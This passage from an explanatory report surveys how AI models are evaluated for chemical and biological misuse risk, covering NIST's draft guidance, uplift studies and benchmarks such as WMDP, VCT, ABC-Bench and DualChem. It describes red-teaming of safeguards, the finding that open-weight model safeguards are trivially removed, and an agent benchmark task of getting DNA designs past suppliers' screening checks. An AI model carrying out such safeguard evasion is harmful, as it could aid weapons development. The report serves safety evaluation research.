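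Turning a category into a measurable question takes several steps. Laboratory assistance, for instance, includes troubleshooting. In a harmless example, a school class mixes baker's yeast with sugar and water, but the expected bubbles do not appear. The class's notes record that the water had just boiled. The evaluator gives the model these notes and asks for the most likely cause and a way to check it. The model gets one point for explaining that the heat probably killed the yeast, and another for suggesting that the class repeat the experiment with lukewarm water.

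This item has a clear task and scoring rule, but it does not yet address a threat profile. To address one, the evaluator needs to ask a question such as whether a person without laboratory training finds the cause of a failed procedure more often with the model than with a search engine. That question specifies an actor, a technical barrier and a comparison. The evaluator would also need a varied set of harder, but still benign, problems, since almost any recent model could explain what went wrong with the yeast.

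Table D.4 lists possible tasks for each category but does not match them to types of test. In its comment on the draft, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a US public-private partnership, suggested that NIST pair the categories with evaluation methods or point out which evaluations are still needed. EBRC proposed no other changes to the appendix.

The table also presents the tasks as largely separate, although an actor has to complete them in sequence. NIST says that mapping abilities along a pathway may be more useful. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, likewise support benchmarks built from a framework of the tasks involved. Such a map lets evaluators concentrate on the steps where most people fail. Brent and McKelvey also conclude that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons.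 That is a much stronger claim than Hong and colleagues' trial supports for beginners, and a benchmark organised by steps could help show where the two disagree.

### What outside reviewers cannot see

Developers know their models but depend on government agencies for information about threats. NIST suggests that the agencies could supply suitable threat profiles. Some profiles will be sensitive, and a detailed ranking of scenarios could help an attacker, so developers may have to withhold those profiles and the ranking.

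Because the scenarios are secret, outside reviewers may learn that a developer used the three ranking factors but not which scenario ranked first. They then can't tell whether the developer tested its most worrying scenario or the one that was easiest to test. They also can't compare two developers who both report low risk, because each may have assumed a different actor. Developers could reduce this problem without publishing the scenarios, for example by stating how many they ranked, how they combined the factors, and what share of the highest-ranked scenarios their tests covered.

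Withheld information also has to be protected. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a comment on the second draft, recommends appropriate cybersecurity standards for any sensitive material that developers share with a limited group. A collection of this material would attract hostile states and other attackers because so much of it would be in one place.

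### The case for including biological AI models

NIST's procedure is meant for foundation models, and in practice mostly for language models. In a footnote on scope, NIST acknowledges that people can also misuse many smaller, specialised models, but it leaves them out. Table D.4, for example, has a row for designing agents, but NIST notes that assessing the specialised models that could do this work would need further considerations outside the appendix. The table therefore lists this harm without covering the models that are probably best at causing it.

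The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a September 2024 comment on the first draft of NIST's guidance, argues for including biological models. Its main example is ESM3, a family of protein models released in June 2024. The developers trained ESM3 on data from 2.78 billion proteins, and its largest version has 98 billion parameters. The Center concluded that ESM3 met every part of the 2023 executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model.

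Two parts of that argument are weaker than the rest. As evidence that ESM3 had dangerous abilities or could easily be given them, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that the developers had removed data on viruses and toxins when they trained the open version. This suggests that the developers saw a risk, but it does not show that the model had a dangerous ability, and the Center acknowledged that no public study had tested for one. The second weakness is that the definition requires tens of billions of parameters, which only the largest version has. The open version is based on a model with 1.8 billion, so it falls outside the definition.

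EBRC warned that the models posing the largest threat, such as specialised biological design tools, may not count as foundation models. It supported the appendix as written and asked NIST to work with scientists on these models in a parallel effort. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security instead wanted AI 800-1 itself to cover the largest biological models, with notes on which recommendations don't apply to them.

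The gap matters because these models may create a different kind of risk. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that some of them could advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible, rather than lower the skill needed for existing ones. Of the users in NIST's threat profiles, trained scientists may then be a greater concern than beginners. GovAI also considers it an open question how well computing power predicts what biological tools can do, so regulators can't wait for the models to become large before acting.

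### Testing models that design rather than answer

A question-and-answer test works when experts already know the right answer. The main worry with a biological model is a new design, for which there is no known answer. Experts usually can't tell from a new DNA or protein sequence whether it would be harmful. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that finding out may take a laboratory experiment, and that an output of little concern on its own could become dangerous after other biological tools have processed it.

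Red-teaming a biological model is also riskier than red-teaming a chatbot, which mostly shows whether the chatbot gives non-experts information that experts already have. Testers of a biological model may create dangerous information that did not exist before, and confirming the danger could mean making the thing they are worried about. The Center therefore recommends testing with harmless substitutes, strengthening cybersecurity during red-teaming, and agreeing on a publication policy in advance. It also proposes testing a safeguard by checking whether developers have really removed sensitive biological data from the training set, though it says the methods for this still need work.

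Researchers can do laboratory work on harmless substitutes. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes an experiment in which researchers used generative models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then made working viruses from them. The experiment is good evidence that models can design a working virus that infects bacteria, but it does not establish that they could design one that infects people.

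The most systematic work so far has been on choosing which biological tools to examine. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, built the Global Risk Index for this purpose. They divided the field into eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and found 1,131 tools: 890 through the literature, 196 through experts and 45 through targeted searches. They identified 367 with potential frontier capabilities, selected 57 of those for assessment, and gave each a composite score based on its misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability.

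RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning that they need individual follow-up. It recommends no immediate action for the other 29. Zakaria reports that more than 60% of the red tools were open source, so their developers can't recall them. The researchers deliberately selected advanced tools, so the 23% rated red is not an estimate for biological tools in general.

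The index helps evaluators set priorities but does not replace capability tests, and Zakaria lists deeper evaluation and red-teaming of the priority tools as an urgent next step. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not disclose which 57 tools it assessed. Outsiders therefore can't rescore the same tools to check the results.

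A fixed list also goes out of date quickly, since most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is developing an observatory to track new tools continuously, in which a specialised language model will do the first screening and experts will do the review. RAND will publish summaries and share the details with trusted government users. It also plans a calculator for developers to assess their own tools, but does not intend it as a safety certificate.

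Testing language models and biological tools separately is no longer enough. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) cites evaluations in which agents based on language models could already select and operate several biological tools at a basic level. Such an agent could let someone use a design tool without the training it normally requires. In 2025, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked for more emphasis on testing models and tools together, which the draft mentions only briefly. Developers of language models should therefore test them with biological tools connected, even if each part seems acceptable alone.

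### Pandemics first or a wider range of harms

The remaining choice is how much testing each kind of harm should get. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argues that developers should test first for pandemic-scale risks, including pandemics in animals and plants. Once such an outbreak begins, there may be little chance of containing it. The Center prioritizes models that could make it much easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or survive only in laboratories, or to create new agents that could cause a pandemic. It also objects to broad test questions, such as whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning", because developers interpret them differently and the results are hard to compare.

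RAND took a similar approach in a 2026 report on biological defence, which concentrates on events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. Guerra puts confirmed deaths from COVID-19 at about 7 million, so an event ten times as deadly would kill about 70 million people. To add the same number of expected deaths, a model would have to raise the probability of a local attack that kills 700 people by 100,000 times as much. This is the main argument for starting with pandemics, and it holds even if the estimates are wrong by a factor of a hundred.

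The case for focusing on pandemics depends on the model making one more likely. If a model can't yet help with any of the steps that currently stop attackers from causing a pandemic, it adds no expected deaths from one, however many people a pandemic could kill. The same model might already help an untrained person with a smaller attack. Tests that cover only pandemics would miss this, and also miss chemical weapons, which can't spread from person to person.

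NIST takes the wider view in its appendix, which covers chemical as well as biological agents, includes economic and environmental damage, and recommends scenarios with different scales of harm. EBRC called this framework reasonable and thorough, but that supports the wider view only indirectly, because EBRC did not discuss whether pandemics should come first.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security would widen the scope by giving more weight to accidents, which NIST's appendix mentions in a single sentence. Most people who use these models have good intentions, so the Center expects a significant share of the harm to be accidental. A model might give a researcher instructions for making a supposedly harmless substance that turns out to be toxic.

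The dispute matters more for expensive tests than for cheap ones. A benchmark with hundreds of questions can cover many kinds of harm, but a developer that can afford only one laboratory study has to choose. The expected-deaths argument supports choosing a study related to pandemics. Direct evidence is also hardest to obtain there, because the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wants NIST to discourage developers from closely imitating the synthesis of dangerous, transmissible agents. Developers would have to test the most severe scenarios with safer tasks that are less like the real one.

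## Choosing the kind of test

Appendix C of NIST's January 2025 draft breaks the choice of a test into five parts: where the model works, how evaluators grade it, whether it works alone or with a person, whether the result needs a comparison to be meaningful, and how the test relates to the misuse itself. Evaluators can combine the options fairly freely, producing tests that range from a multiple-choice exam marked by computer to a laboratory trial with volunteers.

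### Where the model works and how evaluators grade it

An evaluator could test a model on the problem of the school class whose yeast failed to bubble in several environments. In the simplest environment, the evaluator gives the model the class's notes as a fixed question and scores the reply. The evaluator can also let the model use tools, such as a literature search, or give it a whole computer to analyse the class's measurements. In a test with human interaction, a pupil describes the problem in a chat, and the model may have to ask how hot the water was. In a physical test, the pupil follows the model's advice and the evaluator checks whether the yeast bubbles. If that costs too much, the pupil can work in a virtual laboratory, or a second model can play the pupil.

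Changing the test environment can raise or lower a model's score. According to NIST, pilot studies by the US and UK AI safety institutes showed that models did better on DNA and protein sequence tasks when they could run Python code and bioinformatics software. A fixed question may therefore understate what a user with ordinary software could get from the model. A conversation can lower the score, because the pupil may not mention the hot water, a clue that was in the written notes. A language model playing the pupil may hide this problem by describing the experiment more clearly than a real beginner would.

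Evaluators can grade a model against a known answer, against a rubric, or by its effect on the environment. Known answers make grading easy and repeatable, but they only work for questions that have one. With a rubric, an expert can judge whether a long set of instructions is accurate and precise enough to use. An AI system can apply the rubric instead, though NIST warns that this can introduce further error. Grading by effect removes the risk of rewarding advice that merely sounds right. For example, evaluators can test advice on activating yeast by checking whether the yeast bubbles. But the yeast may also fail because the packet was old, so evaluators need to check the intermediate steps as well as the outcome.

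### The model's role and the kind of result

A test can have the model attempt a task alone or help a person with it. According to NIST, many tasks can't easily be divided into a human part and a model part, so only a test of the two together gives a directly meaningful result. Suppose a model answers 80% of troubleshooting questions correctly, and beginners can carry out 80% of correct instructions. The share of failed experiments that beginners fix with the model's help may not be 64%, the product of the two rates, because they may ask the wrong question, or the model's correct answers may be the hardest to carry out.

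Tests of a model working alone are still useful, particularly for AI agents. If an agent completes the task, the evaluator has direct evidence that the task can be automated. An agent that fails might still help a person who can do the part it could not complete.

Evaluators can treat a result as an absolute measure of risk only when the task represents the real risk well. NIST's biological example is a study in which novices use a model to troubleshoot laboratory protocols similar to those a weapon would need. Results from most other tests are relative to another model or to people. For example, a score of 62% on a biology exam doesn't by itself show how much risk a model poses. If an older model scored 45%, the newer one is better at the exam, but evaluators need separate evidence about the older model's risk before concluding anything about danger.

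Relative results also depend on a fair comparison. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (Righetti, 2024) discusses a test in which models scored well below PhD-level researchers at correcting faulty laboratory protocols. Only the researchers were allowed to use tools, so the gap partly reflected the test conditions. A developer reassured by it could have underestimated a model with web search.

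### Five relations between a test and the misuse task

Failing a test is evidence of safety if every model capable of the misuse task could also pass the test. Passing is evidence of danger if every model that passes could also do the misuse task. Few tests in biology meet both conditions, so evaluators usually have to decide which conclusion they need more.

In a *close match*, the evaluator uses essentially the same tasks as a malicious actor would, or monitors real misuse. Both conclusions are sound for this kind of test, provided that the evaluators tried hard enough and ran it often enough. Security testers can achieve a close match by breaking into a real computer system with the owner's permission. Biology has no equivalent for the most dangerous work, although NIST says close-match laboratory work is typically the most reliable evidence.

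A *safe proxy* removes the danger from the task but keeps the abilities it requires. One example is a study of whether a model helps people make a harmless virus that is technically similar to a dangerous one. Both conclusions are again sound, but only if the safe version is about as hard as the original. A harmless virus may be better documented, so success would overstate the danger. If the proxy is harder than the original, a failure gives false reassurance. In its advice on red-teaming safeguards, NIST asks for proxy tasks at least as easy as the real outcome. Applying the same rule here would support the conclusion that a failing model is safe, but it would also make a pass less informative.

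A *subtask* is one step in a longer chain, and a model that fails at a required step fails at the whole task. Suppose a project has five independent steps, all of which must succeed. If the chance of success is 90% at four steps and 10% at the fifth, the chance of completing the project is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 7%. The weakest step limits the overall rate to 10%, however good the model is at the rest. If all we know is that the model succeeds at one step 90% of the time, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. NIST therefore suggests testing steps that are particularly challenging or inaccessible, since these are the most likely to limit the overall rate.

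A failed subtask is less reassuring if the user can try repeatedly. Someone with a 10% chance per attempt has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The failure is also reassuring only about actors who couldn't complete the step some other way. Righetti gives the example of a beginner who has never used a pipette, and argues that such skills often take months to learn from experienced scientists. A commenter on Righetti's post called this a very thin line of defence, because many people have science degrees and some learn to pipette at school.

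A test that needs *similar skills* has an even looser link to the misuse task. Experts judge that the two draw on related abilities, but neither task contains the other. Passing and failing both shift the estimate of risk, by an amount that depends on how similar the skills are. When the tasks are distantly related, NIST would use the evidence only where a large error is acceptable, such as in setting a cautious limit on what the model might be able to do.

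Biology tests vary a lot in how closely they resemble real-world work. *AI and biological risk* reports the view of Epoch AI, a research organisation, that a test of practical virology knowledge is much more informative about real-world risk than two broader question sets, because it targets know-how that people rarely write down. This argument is reasonable, but it rests on the content of the questions. It would be stronger with evidence that models with higher scores also help people more in a laboratory. Such evidence would show what Salaudeen and colleagues call predictive validity, a test's ability to predict a later outcome. When this evidence is missing, NIST suggests using several comparable tasks. This helps most when the tasks have different weaknesses, since three written exams can all miss the same practical difficulty.

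A *simpler task* is one that experts are confident is much easier than the misuse, even if they are unsure how the two are related. Failing it is good evidence that a model is safe, but passing it shows little. For example, a model that can't answer basic questions about cells is unlikely to guide a complex biological project, but correct answers wouldn't show that it could guide one. The task also has to be easier for the model, not just for people. A model may misread a simple diagram and still give expert advice in writing, so failing a test made of diagrams wouldn't show that it was safe.

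### Why simpler tasks have lost most of their use

Simple tests were helpful while models failed them. Righetti quotes results from the UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, showing that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. By 2024 the best models matched biology PhD students on harder questions written to be difficult to look up. The students had an hour for each question and could use the internet.

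A simple test can become less informative as models improve. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model could help with a misuse task, and that a model with this ability would pass the test 99% of the time. If models without the ability pass half the time, a failure lowers the estimate from 10% to about 0.2%, and a pass raises it to about 18%. Now suppose that models without the ability have improved at everything else and pass 95% of the time. A pass then leaves the estimate almost unchanged, at 10.4%, and the developer has about a 95% chance of getting that result, so the test rarely helps rule out the ability.

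If a model matches human experts on a task simpler than the misuse task, the developer learns that the model can do the simpler task at expert level, but not how much more it can do. NIST made an exception for designing biological agents and testing them by computer, where models did not yet match experts as often. That exception was based on models from 2024, so evaluators should check that current models still fail a design test before relying on the exception.

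Developers have had to change their safety arguments as a result. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use such weapons. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes the company as saying that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Anthropic chose the stronger protections as a precaution because it no longer had evidence that the model was safe, and it did not claim to have shown that the model was dangerous.

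Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* explains that once a developer can no longer argue that a model is unable to do something dangerous, the developer has to argue that its countermeasures would stop the harm. Evaluators then have to test those countermeasures.

The other response is to make capability tests harder. Righetti objects to doing this one step at a time, because developers may run out of harder tests before the evidence is strong enough for decision-makers to justify costly action. He proposes starting from a test that would convince most people and working backwards. In his hypothetical test, non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Each person gets $50,000, a secure laboratory and perhaps three months. With 153 participants, the number in Hong and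 colleagues' trial, those budgets alone would total about $7.7 million.

People could still dispute the results of that trial. Righetti himself asks who counts as a non-expert, and whether a 5% success rate would justify drastic action or whether it would take 50%. He suggests that people agree on the tests in advance, which is useful even if nobody runs the full trial, because they have to set the threshold before they know which one would support their position.

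### Four types of biological evaluation

In Appendix D.2, NIST describes four common types of evaluation for chemical and biological misuse. *Automated benchmarks* are standard question sets, usually with hundreds or thousands of items. *Assistant task evaluations* test whether the model gives usable guidance on a specific task, with requests ranging from a short query to a complete protocol. In *expert model assessment*, specialists judge the model's answers or explore its abilities in conversation, sometimes while playing a malicious user. *Uplift studies* can involve a computer task, a paper plan for a whole project, or laboratory work.

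The costs and times below are relative judgements. NIST describes laboratory studies as the most comprehensive and resource-intensive type but gives no prices or durations.

| Type | Cost | Time | Closeness to the real task | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | Low per run, though good questions are expensive to write | Short once the questions exist | Low; open-ended questions come closer than multiple choice | The model knows the answers but can't help anyone use them, or every strong model passes |
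| Assistant task | Moderate, because experts write the rubric and often grade | Longer, depending on the grading | Medium; the request is realistic but nobody acts on the reply | A convincing protocol gets a high mark but would fail in the laboratory |
| Expert assessment | Moderate to high, because few people have the expertise | Depends on how many experts take part and for how long | Medium; the conversation is realistic but the user is an expert | Experts disagree, or ask questions a beginner wouldn't think of |
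| Uplift study | High, and highest in a laboratory | Often weeks or months for laboratory work | High in a laboratory, lower on paper | Too few participants to detect an effect, or the models are outdated before the results appear |

The table shows why automated benchmarks are so common. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which introduces the draft AI 800-2, recommends them particularly when time, expertise or resources are short, but says they can't meet every objective. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance*, the draft describes them as best for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable, and less effective where a human takes part. This limits their use in biology, where much of what evaluators want to know involves a human taking part.

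The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses a slightly different scheme of benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. Its red-team exercises resemble NIST's expert assessment in that people question the model freely and can find risks that nobody thought to include in a benchmark, but they also emphasise testing whether safeguards withstand an adversary. A developer that reports a successful "red-team exercise" should therefore say whether its experts found no dangerous ability or merely couldn't get past the safeguards.

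Researchers disagree about how much to rely on the cheaper types of test. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues against relying on or mandating assessments that lack theoretical validity or methodological rigour, and calls for studies with clear controls and realistic conditions. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* agrees that uplift studies on biological tasks would be the strongest evidence, but still considers other evaluations important. SecureBio develops such evaluations, so it has an interest in the answer, but its position is also more practical because a developer can't run a laboratory trial on every version of a model.

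The types of test are most useful when evaluators use the results of one to improve another. NIST suggests that an organisation running yearly laboratory studies could design its benchmarks around the abilities that mattered in those studies. Evaluators could also check whether the replies that experts rated highly were the ones that helped people succeed. If they were not, the rubric needs changing, which evaluators could not have learned from the rubric scores alone.

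### Comparison with a known model

Developers can also use the results of an expensive trial to judge other models. In NIST's example, researchers have tested model A in laboratory uplift studies. The developer of model B runs no trial but finds that B scores significantly lower than A on questions about laboratory troubleshooting. NIST suggests that the developer might conclude that B's risk is manageable, and considers the method especially valuable for organisations with limited resources.

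To see what follows, write *q* for a model's score on the questions and *u* for the uplift it gives. If models with higher scores always give at least as much uplift, then

*q*(B) < *q*(A) implies *u*(B) ≤ *u*(A).

As long as the assumption about scores and uplift holds, the trial of A therefore sets an upper limit on the uplift from B, so if the trial showed that A's uplift was too small to be a concern, B's is too.

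The inference in NIST's own example is weaker, because the trial found that model A provides "sufficient uplift for viral synthesis". The draft doesn't explain what the uplift is sufficient for, but the natural reading is that A's uplift is a concern. In that case, the upper limit on B's uplift is too high to be reassuring. Suppose A raises the success rate by 40 percentage points and the developer considers anything above 10 unacceptable. B could raise it by 30 points, which is well below A's uplift but still unacceptable. To conclude that B is acceptable, the developer needs a third model that a trial has shown to provide less than 10 points of uplift, and B must score no higher than that model.

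Even the sound version depends on several assumptions:

- The questions must measure what limits people in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that the link between scores and uplift may be loose.
- Evaluators must try equally hard with both models and give them the same tools. A low score is the convenient result for B's developer, which therefore has little incentive to improve B's prompts.
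- Neither model should have an unfair advantage on the questions. If A saw the answers in training and B did not, B may score lower and still be the more helpful model.
- B must not be better at something the questions leave out, such as interpreting a photograph of a failed experiment.
- The people in the trial must resemble the actor in the threat profile.

The trial must also be precise enough to rule out a worrying effect, because a trial can fail to detect an effect that exists. For Hong and colleagues' trial, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly −9 to +6 percentage points for the change in completion rate, though this range is itself uncertain because so few people finished. A developer whose model is weaker than those in the trial could argue that the model probably wouldn't raise beginners' completion rate on those tasks by more than about 6 points. But a 6-point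 increase would nearly double the 6.6% completion rate of people who worked without a model.

The risk each model poses also depends on its safeguards, so a conclusion about uplift is not enough to compare their risks. RAND tested several open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and found that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. If A is available only through a monitored service and B's developer publishes its weights, B may pose the greater risk even though it is less capable.

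The comparison also gives no upper limit on uplift for a model that scores higher than every model in a completed trial. The newest and most capable models usually do, because a laboratory trial takes months and developers release stronger models in the meantime. The method therefore works best for smaller developers whose models are less capable than the leading ones. Developers of the leading models have to run new trials themselves or make their decisions without that limit.

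## Question benchmarks in biology and chemistry

Automated question benchmarks are the biology tests that AI developers report most often. In June 2025 Ho and Berg reviewed the documents that companies publish with their models. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They were the only results that outsiders could easily compare between companies and over time, because the companies described most of their other tests too briefly.

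### How experts build a benchmark

Specialists write the questions and decide which answers are correct, and other specialists check their work. For *BioTIER*, the refusal benchmark, 15 people with doctorates wrote every prompt by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval. The team then looked for topics the set had missed and wrote prompts to cover them.

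At least two experts from different organisations checked the questions in the chemistry part of WMDP, a 2024 benchmark, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents an AI model called Beam. Reviewers are most useful when they make different mistakes. If two reviewers each independently miss a fifth of the errors, only 1 error in 25 gets past both. Two colleagues from the same laboratory may share a misconception, so the second review catches fewer errors.

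Benchmark developers also have to decide what to leave out and what to keep private. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio excluded overtly hazardous material from its virology test and has kept several later benchmarks non-public (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026, *2025 in Review*). Secrecy keeps dangerous details from people who might misuse them and test answers out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the questions.

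Many older benchmarks are multiple choice. A computer can mark them instantly, but a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. SecureBio uses two stricter formats. In a multiple-response question, the model must select all the correct answers. With five statements, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible selections, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time. In an open question, the model writes its own answer, and a grader checks it against a list of points the answer must or must not contain.

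Open-ended answers take longer to grade. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a program to grade the step-by-step instructions that a language model wrote for common laboratory procedures. The results suggested that the model could give relevant instructions, but the researchers wanted a more rigorous study of the grader's accuracy before drawing firm conclusions.

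Finally, the developers measure how well people do on the same questions. A score of 40% is high when specialists score 22%. Recruiting the specialists is laborious. *Behind the ChemBench Paper* describes how a chemist built a web platform that could display molecules and track each person's progress, then struggled to manage the colleagues who took part. Many of the models outperformed the chemistry PhD students in that study.

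### WMDP and LAB-Bench

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. It has 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry, and others on cybersecurity. Its developers wanted to measure this knowledge in models and to support unlearning, which means changing a trained model to remove specific knowledge. Successful unlearning should lower a model's WMDP score, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that a lower score does not show that the knowledge is completely or permanently gone.

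Ho and Berg compare many of the WMDP questions to a science quiz. These questions test recall of facts, which is useful for checking whether unlearning worked but only distantly related to laboratory work.

LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse released the same year, is closer to a biologist's job. Its multiple-choice questions cover reading figures, working with DNA and protein sequences, planning cloning experiments and correcting protocols. FutureHouse designed it to test whether a model would make a useful research assistant, not to measure dangerous abilities. Ho and Berg question the protocol part in particular, which asks the model to spot artificial errors that FutureHouse put into published protocols. Real mistakes may look different, and someone intent on misuse could look up the correct version.

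On most public biology benchmarks, models scored below human experts in early 2023 and were approaching perfect scores by mid-2025. Ho and Berg considered both WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated by then, meaning the best models scored too high for either benchmark to separate them.

Some models still score well below the ceiling. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, gives results between 58.6% and 78.2% on WMDP's chemistry questions. These scores depend partly on the method. The evaluators did not let the models write out an answer. They gave each model the question and options, *x*, and took whichever label the model considered most probable:

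predicted answer = the label *a* in {A, B, C, D} with the highest log *p*(*a* | *x*).

This procedure takes little compute and leaves no doubt about which option the model chose, but it prevents a model that would normally reason before answering from doing so. Two WMDP scores are therefore comparable only if the evaluators used the same procedure.

### The Virology Capabilities Test and its successors

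SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. Its 322 questions, many with images, cover practical work in a virology laboratory, especially working out why an experiment has failed. The question writers aimed for answers that people could not find online. Much of the test concerns tacit knowledge, which scientists pick up from experience and rarely write down.

Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares this with 43.8% for a leading model. In April 2026, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in SecureBio's testing, with the external filter for biological content switched off. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, so the best current score may well be higher.

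GPT-5.5 outperformed every expert who had taken the virology test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. SecureBio describes this as the 100th percentile, but the percentile compares the model only with the experts SecureBio recruited, many of whom answered only some of the questions. GPT-5.5 leads the average expert by enough that this limitation probably doesn't change the conclusion that it outperforms experts on written virology questions.

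SecureBio has since built three related tests, and ran them on the same version of GPT-5.5.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5 | Models that scored higher on the questions they answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 52.0% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | 56.2% | Claude Opus 4, which refused over half |
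| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work on pathogens of high concern | 64.7% | Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90%; GPT-5.4, which refused 35% |
| World Class Bio | Rare knowledge that only a few leading experts have; 96 open questions | 53.2% | GPT-5.2 Pro (63.2%), GPT-5.4 (57.2%) and GPT-5.2 (56.2%), which each refused about 16% |

The last column shows how refusals complicate a capability score. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and answers 7 of the other 10 correctly. If the evaluator counts refusals as wrong answers, the model scores 7% and looks incapable. If the evaluator leaves refusals out, the model scores 70%, but on only ten questions, which may be easier than the ones it refused. Neither score is a good estimate of the model's capability.

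### Benchmarks for agents

A model that can answer questions about a task may not be able to carry it out, so the newer benchmarks give an AI agent software tools and grade the files it produces. *ABC-Bench* has three tasks: designing DNA fragments, getting a design past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and programming a laboratory robot that handles liquids. Its developers chose these tasks as steps along one possible route to harm, and acknowledge that the benchmark does not test the route's other steps.

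For the human baseline, the researchers recruited biologists with a relevant doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of laboratory work in molecular biology, and at least two years of programming. They had up to five hours per task, received $200 for each one they finished, and could not use AI. They averaged 33% on fragment design, 22% on getting past the checks, and 20% on programming the robot. Between 9 and 13 people attempted each task, so these averages are rough.

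The researchers ran eight models ten times on each task. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on fragment design in every run, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same on the robot task. Models did worst on the supplier checks, which have no published procedure, and three models refused that task every time. Every model beat the median expert on the tasks it attempted.

Some of the experts' errors were in programming rather than biology, so part of the models' advantage is in writing code. The scoring slightly favored the experts, because the researchers corrected simple typing errors in the experts' scripts before marking them. Even so, the result mainly shows that an agent can do computer-based work that would otherwise need someone trained in both biology and programming.

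*ABC-Bench* also tested one task in a laboratory. An older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, wrote scripts for a robot to carry out a routine DNA assembly with a commercial kit. A human assistant described the set-up, sent photographs of the robot, and passed error messages back to the model. All three attempts produced the correct DNA. The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulation, probably because it did not always check its own work in the simulation. This is stronger evidence than any written answer, but it covers only three attempts at one standard procedure, with equipment and materials already in place.

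ABLE, SecureBio's other benchmark for agents, has nine tasks spanning a protein design project, in which the agent chooses and operates specialised biological models. Mueller and Donoughe report that agents use these tools effectively but apply their knowledge inconsistently across a multi-step project. GPT-5.5 matched other leading models when it did not refuse, but it refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little.

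ABLE's evaluators also have to grade new designs. For some tasks they compare the agent's answer with a reference, but in one task they use other biological models to predict whether the new protein would have the intended properties. A design could satisfy these predictions and still fail in a laboratory.

### DualChem

Chemistry had fewer tests of this kind until October 2026, when the data and testing company Scale AI released DualChem. It is the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISSI, the NIST centre that evaluates AI models. The two announced a joint research agreement in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the benchmark's subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

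DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as molecular design, synthesis procedures and information management. Experts assembled the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. The questions are realistic and could come from either a legitimate chemist or someone intending misuse, whereas earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests. Scale AI keeps the questions private.

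Scale ran DualChem on roughly 30 leading models. Typical accuracy was about 50%, and the best models reached about 67%. The benchmark is therefore far from saturated, and developers can still use it to tell strong models apart. FedScoop reports no score for human chemists, so it isn't clear whether a professional would score above or below 67%.

Scale also compared the models' ratings of how serious the dual-use concern was for each question with experts' ratings, and the two differed considerably. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dual-use, it usually answered. Madhu Sehwag, the research lead at Scale, told FedScoop that this surprised her most. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such relationship.

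A model may be right to answer a question it has flagged as dual-use, since most such questions also have ordinary uses. It is more worrying that whether the models answered was unrelated to risk and benefit, because this suggests that recognizing a danger had little influence on what they did next. Developers can't assume that a model that identifies risky questions well will also handle them well.

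Sehwag described the project as a study of how much uplift a novice could get from a language model. The reported figures do not measure that uplift, because the models were tested alone.

### Shortcuts and wrong answer keys

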